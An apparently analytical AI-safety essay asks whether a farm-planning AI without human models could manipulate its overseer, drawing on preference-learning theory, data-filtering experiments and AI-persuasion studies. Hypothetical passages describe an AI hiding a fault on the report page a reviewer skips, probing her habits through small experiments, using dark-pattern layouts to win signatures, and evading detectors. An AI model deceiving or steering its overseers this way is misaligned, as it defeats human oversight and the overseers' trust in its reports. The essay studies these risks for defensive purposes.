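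Cutler and Condon extracted factors from the similarities between adjectives in language models instead of using a survey. For 435 adjectives from an earlier survey, they compared their factors with the survey's using a congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two factors have the same pattern across all the adjectives. The first three factors scored 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. The structure was similar with other models and with much longer lists of adjectives, but two of the Big Five, neuroticism and openness, appeared only weakly and inconsistently.

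Some of this agreement may reflect the meanings of words more than facts about people. Survey respondents who call themselves "talkative" will probably also call themselves "chatty" because the words have similar meanings, and a language model will place them close together for the same reason. Cutler and Condon accept that their data reflect meaning and not judgements of behaviour. They start from the theory that word meanings and judgements of behaviour have the same structure because languages develop words for the differences between people that matter.

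If that theory is roughly right, a text-trained system has the information it needs to form stereotypes like Grundy's without anyone writing them. When a manager calls the agronomist "careful", the system can guess which other adjectives probably apply to her, but it has no information about her until someone supplies that first word.

### Preferences in the state of the field

If designers removed every human concept from the task language, the data would still contain evidence of human interests. *Thoughts on Human Models* mentions work by Shah and others on using information about human preferences that is latent in the world. On the farm, the camera images show straight rows of carrots and a hedge that nobody has cut down in thirty years. Neither would be there if people hadn't wanted it, or at least tolerated it. A system could use this evidence to avoid damaging things nobody thought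 to mention, such as the hedge.

The field also contains evidence of people's mistakes and habits, such as thistles that tired workers missed and a muddy track where someone takes a shortcut across the corner. These traces come from the few people who work on this farm, whereas the word "weed" would mean much the same on fifty farms. The sensors may therefore reveal more about particular people than the vocabulary does.

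### Which vocabulary the planner needs

Of the three forms, only the bare list can reveal its makers' interests and nothing else. Labelled photographs also reveal something about how people see and, if the labellers were careless, about the mistakes they make. Vectors learned from text reveal general psychology, including which words people find pleasant and which traits they expect to go together. Even a bare list can contain psychology if it defines a response-dependent term. For example, a rule that a "clear" sentence has at most twelve words is a claim about readers, even though applying it only requires counting words.

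This is a problem for designers, because managers would rather type ordinary sentences than codes, and the programs that handle ordinary sentences best have learned from text. A four-word task language could then come with a full set of human associations. One solution is to use a language model only to translate the manager's sentence into a code for an action, a field and a class of plant. With 20 actions, 5 fields and 3 classes, there are 300 possible commands, so each one carries at most about 8.2 bits to the planner. The planner never receives the vectors, and the manager can check the command before it runs.

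The arrangement fails if the same language model also writes the report. Although the planner would have information only about plants, the part of the system that chooses words for the agronomist would contain information about which words people like to hear.

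## Whether a capable system could build a model of people from a few clues

The farm's bare list holds at most 317 bits, nearly all of them about plants. A weak program uses the list only to sort seedlings, but a much stronger one might also infer something about whoever wrote it.

The agronomist might lose interest while filling in the list and mark the last twenty species as "neither". If the finished list has 10 crops, 60 weeds and 130 entries marked "neither", a random order would put "neither" in all of the last twenty places about once in 10,000 lists. If one list-maker in 100 gives up early, and a tenth of those do so with exactly twenty entries left, giving up produces this ending in one list in 1,000. The odds are then about ten to one that the author gave up.

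This arithmetic is easy for anyone who already has the idea that list-makers get bored. A planner that has only had data on plants would have to come up with that idea itself and estimate how often they get bored.

### A message from the stars

Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable mind to work out a great deal from a few clues. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a short story about an Earth where geniuses are common. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one every second, in a binary pattern. After six or seven weeks they have delivered 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. A second batch arrives ten years later, and others follow. Scientists conclude that the bits encode pictures of objects moving in a five-dimensional space. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, they show some researchers only the first 32 of a picture's 256 rows and check whether the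 resulting theories predict the rest.

Millennia later, some of the objects start making signs with their tentacles, apparently to teach the humans to say "rock". The humans infer that the aliens are rather slow. They reconstruct how such creatures might have evolved, guess at their psychology, and make a successful plan to persuade them to let humanity out of the simulation it seems to be living in.

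Yudkowsky argues that people badly underestimate how much one can learn from a little data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. But he accepts that one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

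The first limit does not protect the farm, because identifying the page the agronomist skips takes only 3 bits. The second limit is more useful, because a system cannot infer her habits from the list if nothing links the entries to them, however intelligent the system is.

The story is also a weaker case for inference from a few clues than it first appears. Each picture holds about 13,000 times as much information as the farm's list, and the humans receive a long series of them. They begin guessing at the aliens' psychology only after the aliens appear on screen and try to communicate. They can't start persuading the aliens until the aliens explain how to reply, so the manipulation depends on a two-way channel. The persuasion then takes about thirty minutes on the aliens' clock, during which the humans are still learning about them.

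### Frames of a falling apple

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed the claim about the apple. The first few images rule out a huge number of possible worlds, but the returns diminish quickly, and the twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds very little. More data doesn't help if it is the wrong data, such as images from a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on.

Newton's law of gravity is a good example of a theory that is hard to infer from the wrong data. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video they fall side by side at the same rate, not towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. Simpler theories fit the pictures better, such as that the ground exerts a constant force or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall, Newton's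 theory needs an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the frame. The essay's two pictures, of an apple and of grass, were computer graphics made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

titotal concludes that deduction needs observations that are fit for purpose, which usually means an experiment that isolates one variable. This applies to people with more force than to physics, because the laws of physics are short and human habits are arbitrary. Very different minds could have evolved on a planet like ours, and most of them would want their carrots free of thistles.

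But unlike titotal's apple-watcher, which can only watch, the farm system sends a report every morning and may find out whether the agronomist signed. If it can move one item from page two to page seven and change nothing else, it can run the kind of experiment titotal says is necessary. titotal concedes that a real AI of this kind would be far less constrained than one with two pictures, and doubts that its limits will reassure anyone.

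### What people want and what they do

The other argument that a system can't learn much about people from a little information comes from work on learning people's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as two parts. One is a reward function R, which scores how good each action is for her in each situation. The other is a planner p, which contains all her biases and blind spots and turns R into her behaviour, or policy, π = p(R).

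Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. So if the farm system had a perfect record of what the agronomist wants, that record alone would not rule out any behavior. The designers could add the assumption that she is rational, but a rational person makes no mistakes, and a manipulator needs to predict her mistakes.

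The theorem also works in the other direction. Suppose the agronomist signs every report that opens with good news and refuses every other report, whatever the state of the field. At least four accounts fit her behaviour:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| A healthy crop | Badly: she judges the schedule by the first line of the report |
| To sign reports that open with good news and refuse the rest | Perfectly |
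| To refuse reports that open with good news and sign the rest | She always picks the worse option |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit |

Most people would choose the first account. One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would choose it too, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does the opposite. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, and their argument has three steps:

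1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the behaviour by applying one to the other. A description of the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
2. The last three accounts can each be built from the behaviour with a few extra lines of code, so they are about as short as any account can be.
3. A sensible account needs more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. Experimenters have found, for instance, that irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

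The third step is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. The first two depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language that expresses any chosen account in a single character. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to an account's length, so simplicity can't determine whether the agronomist wants a healthy crop and pursues it imperfectly or wants a dead crop and is very bad at getting one.

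Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, and she calls even though Bob is betting as if he has that hand. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. These two possible rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure in her head might be able to tell which reward she has, provided they knew what the procedure's parts stood for.

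This theorem is a much bigger obstacle for a helpful system than for a manipulative one, so it is less reassuring about manipulation than it sounds. The proof assumes that the observer can already predict the person perfectly in every situation, including those where somebody is manipulating her. All four accounts of the agronomist predict that she will sign a report with good news at the top. That prediction is enough for a system rewarded for signatures, but a system meant to serve her has to choose the right account.

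It also makes manipulation harder to recognise. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in situations where her behaviour serves those preferences badly. Opening with good news to get a bad schedule signed does this on the first account in the table, but gives the agronomist what she wants on the second. The signatures don't show which account is right, although she could probably settle the matter if asked.

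### A missing skill, rebuilt

These limits apply to a system that only draws conclusions from the information it receives. A more capable system might collect what it lacks. In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than people, trained only on science and engineering, would be unable to trick them, because that takes knowledge of people. He was far more worried about a vastly smarter system. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then act against them. He thought one could at least hope that a system trained under human oversight was really trying to help. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on systems without human models forever.

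A commenter on a 2021 discussion between Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Jaan Tallinn suggested that an AI might regain an ability to manipulate people that its designers had disabled. Designers could build the AI out of separate parts and switch off the part that handles manipulation, or make that part give wrong answers. But the AI would also need a general learning part for skills that nobody could build in beforehand, such as repairing a machine that hasn't been invented yet, and that part could learn manipulation from scratch. This could happen even if the AI had no initial interest in manipulation, because influencing people is useful for almost every other goal. The commenter put more hope in a detector that interrupts any reasoning about manipulation, but suspected that a fully reliable one might be impossible to build.

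Both arguments apply only to a system that can decide what to learn and has some way of learning it. A planner that turns 300 possible commands into valve times has neither ability. It would gain both if its designers tried to improve harvests by letting it choose its own experiments and read whatever seemed relevant.

### Agents in general

A system might build part of a model of people without any facts about humans, by reasoning about agents, which are things that have goals and choose actions to reach them. A listener suggested in the questions after the 2021 conversation that an AI might attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human, so long as they were agents. Garrabrant answered that thinking about agents in general was "already scary, but not as scary". Shah said that anyone who wanted to exclude all the reasoning behind a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves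 well until it can safely stop, should probably exclude reasoning about agents in general too.

General reasoning of this kind has some use for manipulation. A system that has never had data on a human being could conclude that an agent who acts on a report will act differently if the report changes, and that an agent with limited time will usually leave something unchecked. These conclusions give the system a reason to look for a gap in the agronomist's checking, but they don't show that she skips page seven. A guess among the eight pages would be right one time in eight. With her verdicts as feedback, the system needs at most seven mornings to find the page, as an earlier example showed.

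Excluding this reasoning may also be hard. Garrabrant worried that any system capable of very powerful work might end up with it. A system that manages its own computing effort already acts a little like an agent making decisions, though he thought it might be able to manage that effort without reasoning about itself. He was unsure which parts of agency are unavoidable, and said that many plans would be in trouble if the wrong parts were.

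The exclusion looks feasible for irrigation, since water doesn't have goals. Pests are harder, because a system that predicts where pigeons will go after a scarecrow appears is reasoning about creatures that want things and can be fooled. Designers could give it a table of pigeon behaviour instead, but people would have to do that reasoning themselves to make the table.

### Facts that have to stay secret

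In 2021, Paul Christiano, who had dismissed the behaviorist genie as too burdensome, considered hiding information about humans for a different purpose. He worried that an AI system trained to answer questions might learn to say what a person would say instead of answering honestly. Imitating the person earns as much reward as honesty when the person is right, and more when the person is wrong. Without information about people, the system could hardly predict their answers, and honesty might become easier to learn than imitation.

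His first objection is that people leave traces everywhere. The things they make reveal something about how they reason and which concepts they find natural. A task language does this, and so does the farm's timetable, since a report every morning except Sunday suggests that its reader needs rest. *Thoughts on Human Models* proposes training AI in virtual worlds generated by a program, which should contain fewer traces than human text and video, though the programmers' habits would presumably still leave some.

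The second objection is that, even if those traces disappear, training a system to answer questions can itself reveal how people picture the world. Suppose the manager asks the farm system each day whether the north field is dry and marks its answers. A soil sensor fails and reads "dry" for a week, although the camera images show puddles. The manager trusts the sensor, so she marks "dry" as correct. Her marks give the system evidence of what she believes and which instrument she relies on. Training also rewards the system for using that evidence, since an honest answer would have lost marks all week.

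Christiano's broadest concern is that the approach relies on keeping a fixed set of facts hidden from a system that keeps improving. Security engineers call this security through obscurity and distrust it because it fails once somebody works out the secret. Human psychology won't keep changing as the system improves. Christiano had more hope for training processes too complex for the system to predict because other AI systems take part in them. He compared this to keeping a secret key or giving the defender more computing power.

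Designers could try to enforce the secrecy. A scheme raised in the discussion of his post has a second network try to extract facts about people from the system's internal state, and trains the system to make that network fail. The second network must not already have those facts, or its success would prove nothing. But if it has too little time or computing power to learn them for itself, the system might be able to store them in a form the second network can't decode. This problem has no easy solution for facts about people in general, because nobody can repeat the training in worlds with different kinds of humans. Facts about a particular agronomist are easier to test for, because other farms have other agronomists.

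Christiano concedes that a system with no information about people would carry no risk of reusing a model of them to answer questions. He thinks a moderate leak of that information might be harmless, though it would make him uncomfortable. He also says that hiding information defeats the particular arguments he had recently given for thinking the problem hard. He might return to the approach if everything else failed, but he was "not nearly that desperate yet".

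His objections are strongest for systems that answer open-ended questions and get better over time. A frozen planner that fills in a form gives people much less to mark, and it doesn't improve between seasons unless someone retrains it.

### Withheld knowledge in language models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a similar kind of secrecy by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data of language models. They flagged documents using a list of key terms, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged ones. The strictest version removed everything flagged, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words).

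The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject when they had to judge each answer on its own. Their general knowledge was not noticeably worse. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the subject by training them on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models still resisted well after 10,000 steps, more than ten times better than safeguards that developers add after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

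The filtered models answered questions well when the relevant information was supplied as text. To test this, the researchers had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers, then gave the filtered models the abstract along with the question. A safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of forbidden topics helped here, but no combination of defences held when further training and supplied text were used together.

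The team also tried teaching the models false biology. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because it made them familiar with the subject's concepts. This is weak evidence against the plan to give an AI a manipulation module with wrong answers.

If knowledge of people behaved the same way, even a capable learner would not easily fill a gap in its training. But the evidence for this is limited. The attempt to restore the knowledge used only about 0.05 percent as many tokens as the original training. The models were small, and the tests measured what they could answer, not what they could discover by experiment. Biological weapons are also a specialised subject with its own vocabulary, whereas a list of key terms for human psychology would have to include ordinary words such as "want", "tired" and "forgot", and would flag most human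 writing.

The result with the abstracts is the more practical warning for designers who manage to train a system without such text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could use this effect by keeping sensitive facts in a separate database that only trusted users can access. On the farm, the same effect could undo years of careful filtering if the manager pasted her notes on the agronomist into the system's instructions.

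## How much persuasion works without knowing the person

Notes on the agronomist would matter less if a message written for nobody in particular already swayed most readers. The view that models of particular people are what make a restricted AI able to manipulate rests on the assumption that such messages achieve little. Researchers have tested this assumption on tens of thousands of people, mostly by having language models argue with them about politics.

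### One message for every reader

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest test. It reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in total, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, so an effect of 7 means a difference of 7 points on the scale, not that 7 percent of people changed sides.

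Some participants read a fixed 200-word message instead of having a conversation. The message by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.60 points more. For GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, conversation added 2.94 points. Hackenburg and colleagues report that GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, but they also describe the conversation as 41 percent more persuasive, which implies about 7.2 points for the message. On either figure, GPT-4o's message had at least two thirds of the effect of a conversation, even though it could not respond to its reader.

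They also gave the models information about the person, in three ways:

- The model's instructions included the person's first rating and her own explanation of it.
- The model trained on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine further facts about each person, such as age, gender and party.
- A second model, which had trained on all of these data, used them to choose between possible replies.

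Averaged over the three methods, this information added 0.43 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. Without it the effect was 8.5 points, so the gain was about 5 percent. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Most of the other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tried made a larger difference:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.43 |
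| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a general instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a fixed message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | 3.50 |

The reward model resembles what a farm system might learn from signatures. It is a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This made a small open-source model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already trained heavily gained much less, 0.63 points on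 average.

The basic reward model is a population model, so a ban on models of individuals would leave it in place.

Hackenburg and colleagues say their result supports theories that people differ little in which messages persuade them. But the 0.43 points measure how well these models used the facts they had, and a better persuader might gain more from the same facts or from different ones.

### What people give away in conversation

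In the personalisation tests, the models without a profile still talked to the person. Someone who disagrees with a housing policy may mention in her first reply that her daughter can't afford the rent, and the model can build its next argument around the daughter. The tests therefore compared a model that started with information about the person with one that picked some up during the conversation. They measured what a profile adds to a conversation, which may be much less than the full value of information about the person.

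A generous estimate of that full value attributes the entire gain from conversation to what the model learned about its reader. For GPT-4.5, that gain was 3.60 points. Adding the 0.43 points from a profile gives about 4 points, compared with 6.9 for the fixed message, so the generic part would still be larger. The full value could be higher than this estimate, because people can argue back in a conversation, and their resistance may hide some of the benefit of adapting to them.

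But the estimate is probably too high, because a conversation also has room for far more facts and arguments than 200 words. Across the eight persuasion strategies the researchers tried, each additional checkable claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in how persuasive the models were.

Later experiments do slightly better at separating the effect of the amount of information from the effect of being able to adapt. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), language models competed with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research,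 but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It beat professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

The researchers then used the AI that had beaten debaters in the first experiment to give them eight hours of coaching. They also restricted the AI so that it took about as long to reply as a debater and wrote about 55 words at a time instead of 294. The restricted AI lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters. Its conversations had almost as many turns as before (6.4 instead of 6.5), so it had nearly as many chances to learn about each person, but the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Shorter messages also leave less room to use what the AI has learned about someone, so the test isn't perfect, but volume looks like the better explanation for the drop.

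The human persuaders' results support the same reading. In 71 percent of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts. The AI's advantage was also statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. If some people had needed a very different approach, we would expect more exceptions.

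Generic skill also affected how much people gave to charity. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what individual donations achieve. People who talked to it gave 14.7 pence more on average than people who talked to canvassers from the firm, which had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

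Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the donation experiment they detected no effect on giving. This fading is reassuring about elections several months away, but less so about the agronomist, who has to sign a schedule only once, on the morning she reads the report.

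### Results for and against tailoring

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) directly compared tailored messages with a generic one. In two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on political topics in schools. One group read a generic message. Another read a message that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader's age, religion, income, occupation, party and other details. In a third group, GPT-4 had the same details and argued with each person over six turns. A fourth group had a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions that might lead people to change their own minds.

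Nearly all of these moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither the tailored message nor the argument did clearly better than the generic message, and the interview was often the weakest. The experiments could have missed differences smaller than about 1.5 points, so they don't rule out a gain of 0.43 points from personalisation.

They fit less well with the gain of about 3 points from conversation in the *Science* experiments. This may be partly because people spent at most a few minutes on the messages and conversations in the American experiments, but an average of nine minutes on the British conversations.

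Even the generic message depended on one fact about its reader, because GPT-4 argued against whichever of the two sides she had just taken. That is at most 1 bit of information. A farm system whose goal is to get a signature wouldn't need even that, since its goal is the same for everyone.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), an earlier experiment, also found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's tailored and untailored political messages. Teeny and Matz warned against treating this as proof that AI can't improve personalised persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model and one way of instructing it, and they expected future experiments to find some advantage from tailoring.

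In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that people rated political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. Matching also affected how much people were willing to give a politician. For every standard deviation by which a participant was more liberal, the politician with liberal messages gained about $2 out of $100 over the one with conservative messages.

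This measures the difference between a message that suits the reader and one that suits her opponents. A generic message might have worked as well as the suitable one, and then the whole difference would come from how badly the wrong message works. Measuring what a system gains from information about its reader requires comparing the tailored message with the single message that works best across all readers.

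*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested generic, targeted and mistargeted appeals. Each participant had 10 cents to divide between themselves and six cancer charities, which asked for money in short social media posts. People and GPT-4.5 wrote the posts. Some were generic, and others addressed one of 24 types of reader, defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw generic posts, posts for their own type and posts for a very different type. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man would see some posts written for young, left-wing women who weren't religious.

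In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts for the reader's own type raised no more than generic posts, and posts for the wrong type raised less. In the second, with 642 people, a post for the reader's own type received 13.7 percent of the bonus on average and a generic post 11.1 percent, a relative gain of almost a quarter, compared with 5 percent in the *Science* experiments. But all six charities were competing for the same 10 cents, so the result shows which posts people preferred, not how much tailoring would raise total giving.

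Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts, but the second used new human posts. Members of each type wrote these for people like themselves and could win a bonus for the best posts. They may well have known what would appeal to their readers better than the first experiment's writers, who had academic training in behavioural science. That would explain why tailoring helped only in the second experiment, although Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring helped. Readers in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's generic and correctly tailored posts as almost equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7.

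Posts aimed at the wrong type did poorly. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a system with only an unreliable clue about its reader did better with its generic message.

People often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi and three colleagues, as evidence for tailoring. As Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Sensed but Not Told*, GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic details about its opponents. That result alone doesn't show that the details made the difference, because more recent models have beaten far more experienced debaters by giving people large amounts of information.

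### Pulse and pupils

The profiles in these experiments contained facts that people had entered in a form, whereas Wei and colleagues gave a chatbot information that people did not choose to share. Each of their 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size during four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the participant had picked. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received a summary of these signals after each reply and was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned only halfway through that the chatbot could use these signals.

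People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53 percent) and in 12 of 46 without them (26 percent). These counts exclude three conversations in which the participant started from a neutral view. On a 1-to-7 scale, opinions moved 0.57 points further with the signals. That is nearly a tenth of the scale's range, which is over twenty times the gain from a profile in the *Science* experiments.

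However, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be a tenth of that size. The researchers recruited participants through university channels, and each participant discussed a different topic in each conversation. The counts also combine conversations from before and after the researchers revealed the sensing.

A more basic problem is that the chatbot received the signals and the instruction to adapt together, so either could have changed how it argued. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6 percent of comparisons when the chatbot had both, 15.1 percent when it had only the instruction, and 2.8 percent when it had only the signals. This shows that the combination changed the replies, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly.

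The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals. On average, 68 percent of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent without them. If plain statements persuade people better than questions do, a chatbot could use them on everyone and get the same benefit without any sensors. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot the same instructions but another participant's heartbeat. If it persuaded people just as much, information about the person wearing the headset would have added nothing.

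For now, the experiment is a reason to study live signals more carefully, but only weak evidence that individual information has a large effect. It also provides useful evidence about covertness. Before people learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive with the signals than without them. Afterwards the difference was 0.33 points and no longer significant, but the signals' effect on people's opinions did not clearly change. One participant reported knowing about the signals but not being able to tell what the chatbot was doing with them. An overseer who reads in the manual that the farm system records how long she spends on each page may be in the same position.

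### From persuasion to manipulation

People can be persuaded without being manipulated. A voter who changes her view of a policy after learning a relevant fact would probably endorse that influence if she understood it. Much of what the AI systems told people was accurate; in the *Science* experiments, the automated fact-checker rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not. The effects of generic messages are therefore an imperfect guide to how well generic manipulation would work.

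Some of the effect would probably count as manipulation on the definition used here, though. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent, even as the model became more persuasive. Choosing replies with the reward model also made open-source models 2.2 percentage points less accurate. In both cases, the incentive to persuade was enough to produce more false claims without anyone asking for them.

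The false claims may be only a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make information up, it became even less accurate but no more persuasive.

People were also poor at noticing false claims, and this didn't depend on the persuader having information about them personally. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Few people would endorse changing their minds because of a false claim they had failed to spot.

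A screen layout can steer people without making any claims. Many websites show visitors a large, bright button for accepting all tracking and put the option to refuse two menus down. Others add extra insurance unless the customer unticks a box. Designers call such layouts dark patterns. Every visitor sees the same layout, and it works on people who are in a hurry or assume that the obvious button is the right one. The organ donation forms mentioned earlier show how strong a default can be.

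The farm system could have a screen like this, with a green "sign" button at the top of the report and a "query this schedule" option that opens a form with twelve fields. A busy agronomist would sign some schedules that she would otherwise have questioned. The system itself might have no information about people, because the person who designed the layout supplied the knowledge of how users behave.

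Designers can correct this before the system goes into use if they lay out the screen themselves and test it on a few agronomists. But if the planner can rearrange the screen and is rewarded for signatures, it can find the same layout by trial and error.

### Where individual differences could be larger

People may be unusually alike in how they respond to political arguments. The experiments mostly test whether facts about someone's background or opinions help a model choose a better argument. A system trying to get a bad schedule past an overseer has options besides argument, such as exploiting what the overseer overlooks, and people may vary much more in what they overlook than in which arguments convince them.

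Suppose every agronomist skips one page of an eight-page report. Thirty percent skip page eight, and 10 percent skip each of the other seven pages. A system that had only these general figures and was trying to hide the broken pump would do best to report it on page eight, where 30 percent of agronomists would miss it. If it also had a record of which page each agronomist skips, it could hide the pump from all of them, a gain of 70 percentage points.

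These numbers are invented, and careful reviewers would be less predictable. But the example shows why a small benefit from personalising political arguments doesn't mean that personalisation adds little to every kind of influence. Age, religion and party are also much less useful for influencing a reviewer than a record of what that person did with the last fifty reports.

The participants in these experiments also had no history with the chatbots and usually had only one conversation with them on each issue. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from people we already know can be unusually effective, and they don't know whether repeated conversations with an AI would strengthen its influence. The farm system writes to the same agronomist every morning. After a month of accurate reports, she may trust it more than any participant trusted the chatbots, and it could exploit that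 trust with a generic message.

The agronomist's expertise might give her some protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more. An agronomist who has walked the north field that week has better information about it than most voters have about a policy, and she can check the carrots herself.

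### What "generic" leaves in

The results suggest that an AI can be dangerous without a model of a particular person. A fixed message moved opinions by about 7 points, and giving the AI a profile of the person added less than half a point to the effect of a conversation. If overseers banned profiles and logs but let a language model write the reports, most of that persuasive ability would remain.

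These systems were "generic" only in the sense that they had no information about the particular reader. The smallest model in the *Science* experiments had half a billion parameters and had trained on 2.4 trillion tokens of text. Text on that scale includes arguments, apologies, sales pitches and complaints, along with people's replies to them. Learning from it gives a system a rich population model.

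The farm's bare list of plants contains no examples of one person persuading another, so GPT-4.5's success with a generic message is almost no evidence of what a planner could do with that list. Neither system has information about the agronomist, but GPT-4.5 has a general model of what a worried reader would like to hear, which the planner lacks.

None of these experiments tested a persuader that had only a task vocabulary. The closest evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes. Among open-source models trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in the computing used for the original training was associated with 1.83 points more persuasion. This is consistent with the idea that broader knowledge of people and their arguments helps, but larger models also write better and make fewer factual mistakes, which could also explain the difference. Even the smallest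 model was trained on far more text than any person could read.

A more informative experiment would train several models of the same size, removing a different amount of text about people from each one's training data, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. It would then give every model the same facts about an irrigation schedule and measure how often each could get a bad schedule approved. If the models trained on little text about people got bad schedules approved no more often than a plain table of valve times did, that would be good evidence that a task vocabulary is safe on its own. If they still did well, designers would have to look for the danger elsewhere, such as in the freedom to choose which facts to leave out.

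Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence mainly concerns the part of the farm system that writes to the agronomist. If that part is a general language model, then even before it has received any signatures, it could write the kind of message that persuaded people in these studies.

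## How systems form models of particular people in use, and how to test for it

A general language model that writes the farm's reports can begin to form an individual model of the agronomist as soon as she writes back, without further training. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during the conversation, but every word it receives affects the values it computes to produce its next word. Some of those values can depend on traits the writer seems to have, such as her age or her knowledge of soil. The values disappear when the conversation ends, though a memory program may save something about her and add it to the next conversation.

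### What wording gives away

In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reads an online complaint about always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The researchers gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each user, including age, income and place of birth. They had labelled the profiles by hand, using search engines and forum names that the models did not have. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5 percent of the time. The labels were themselves inferences and could be wrong, so this figure measures agreement with careful human readers.

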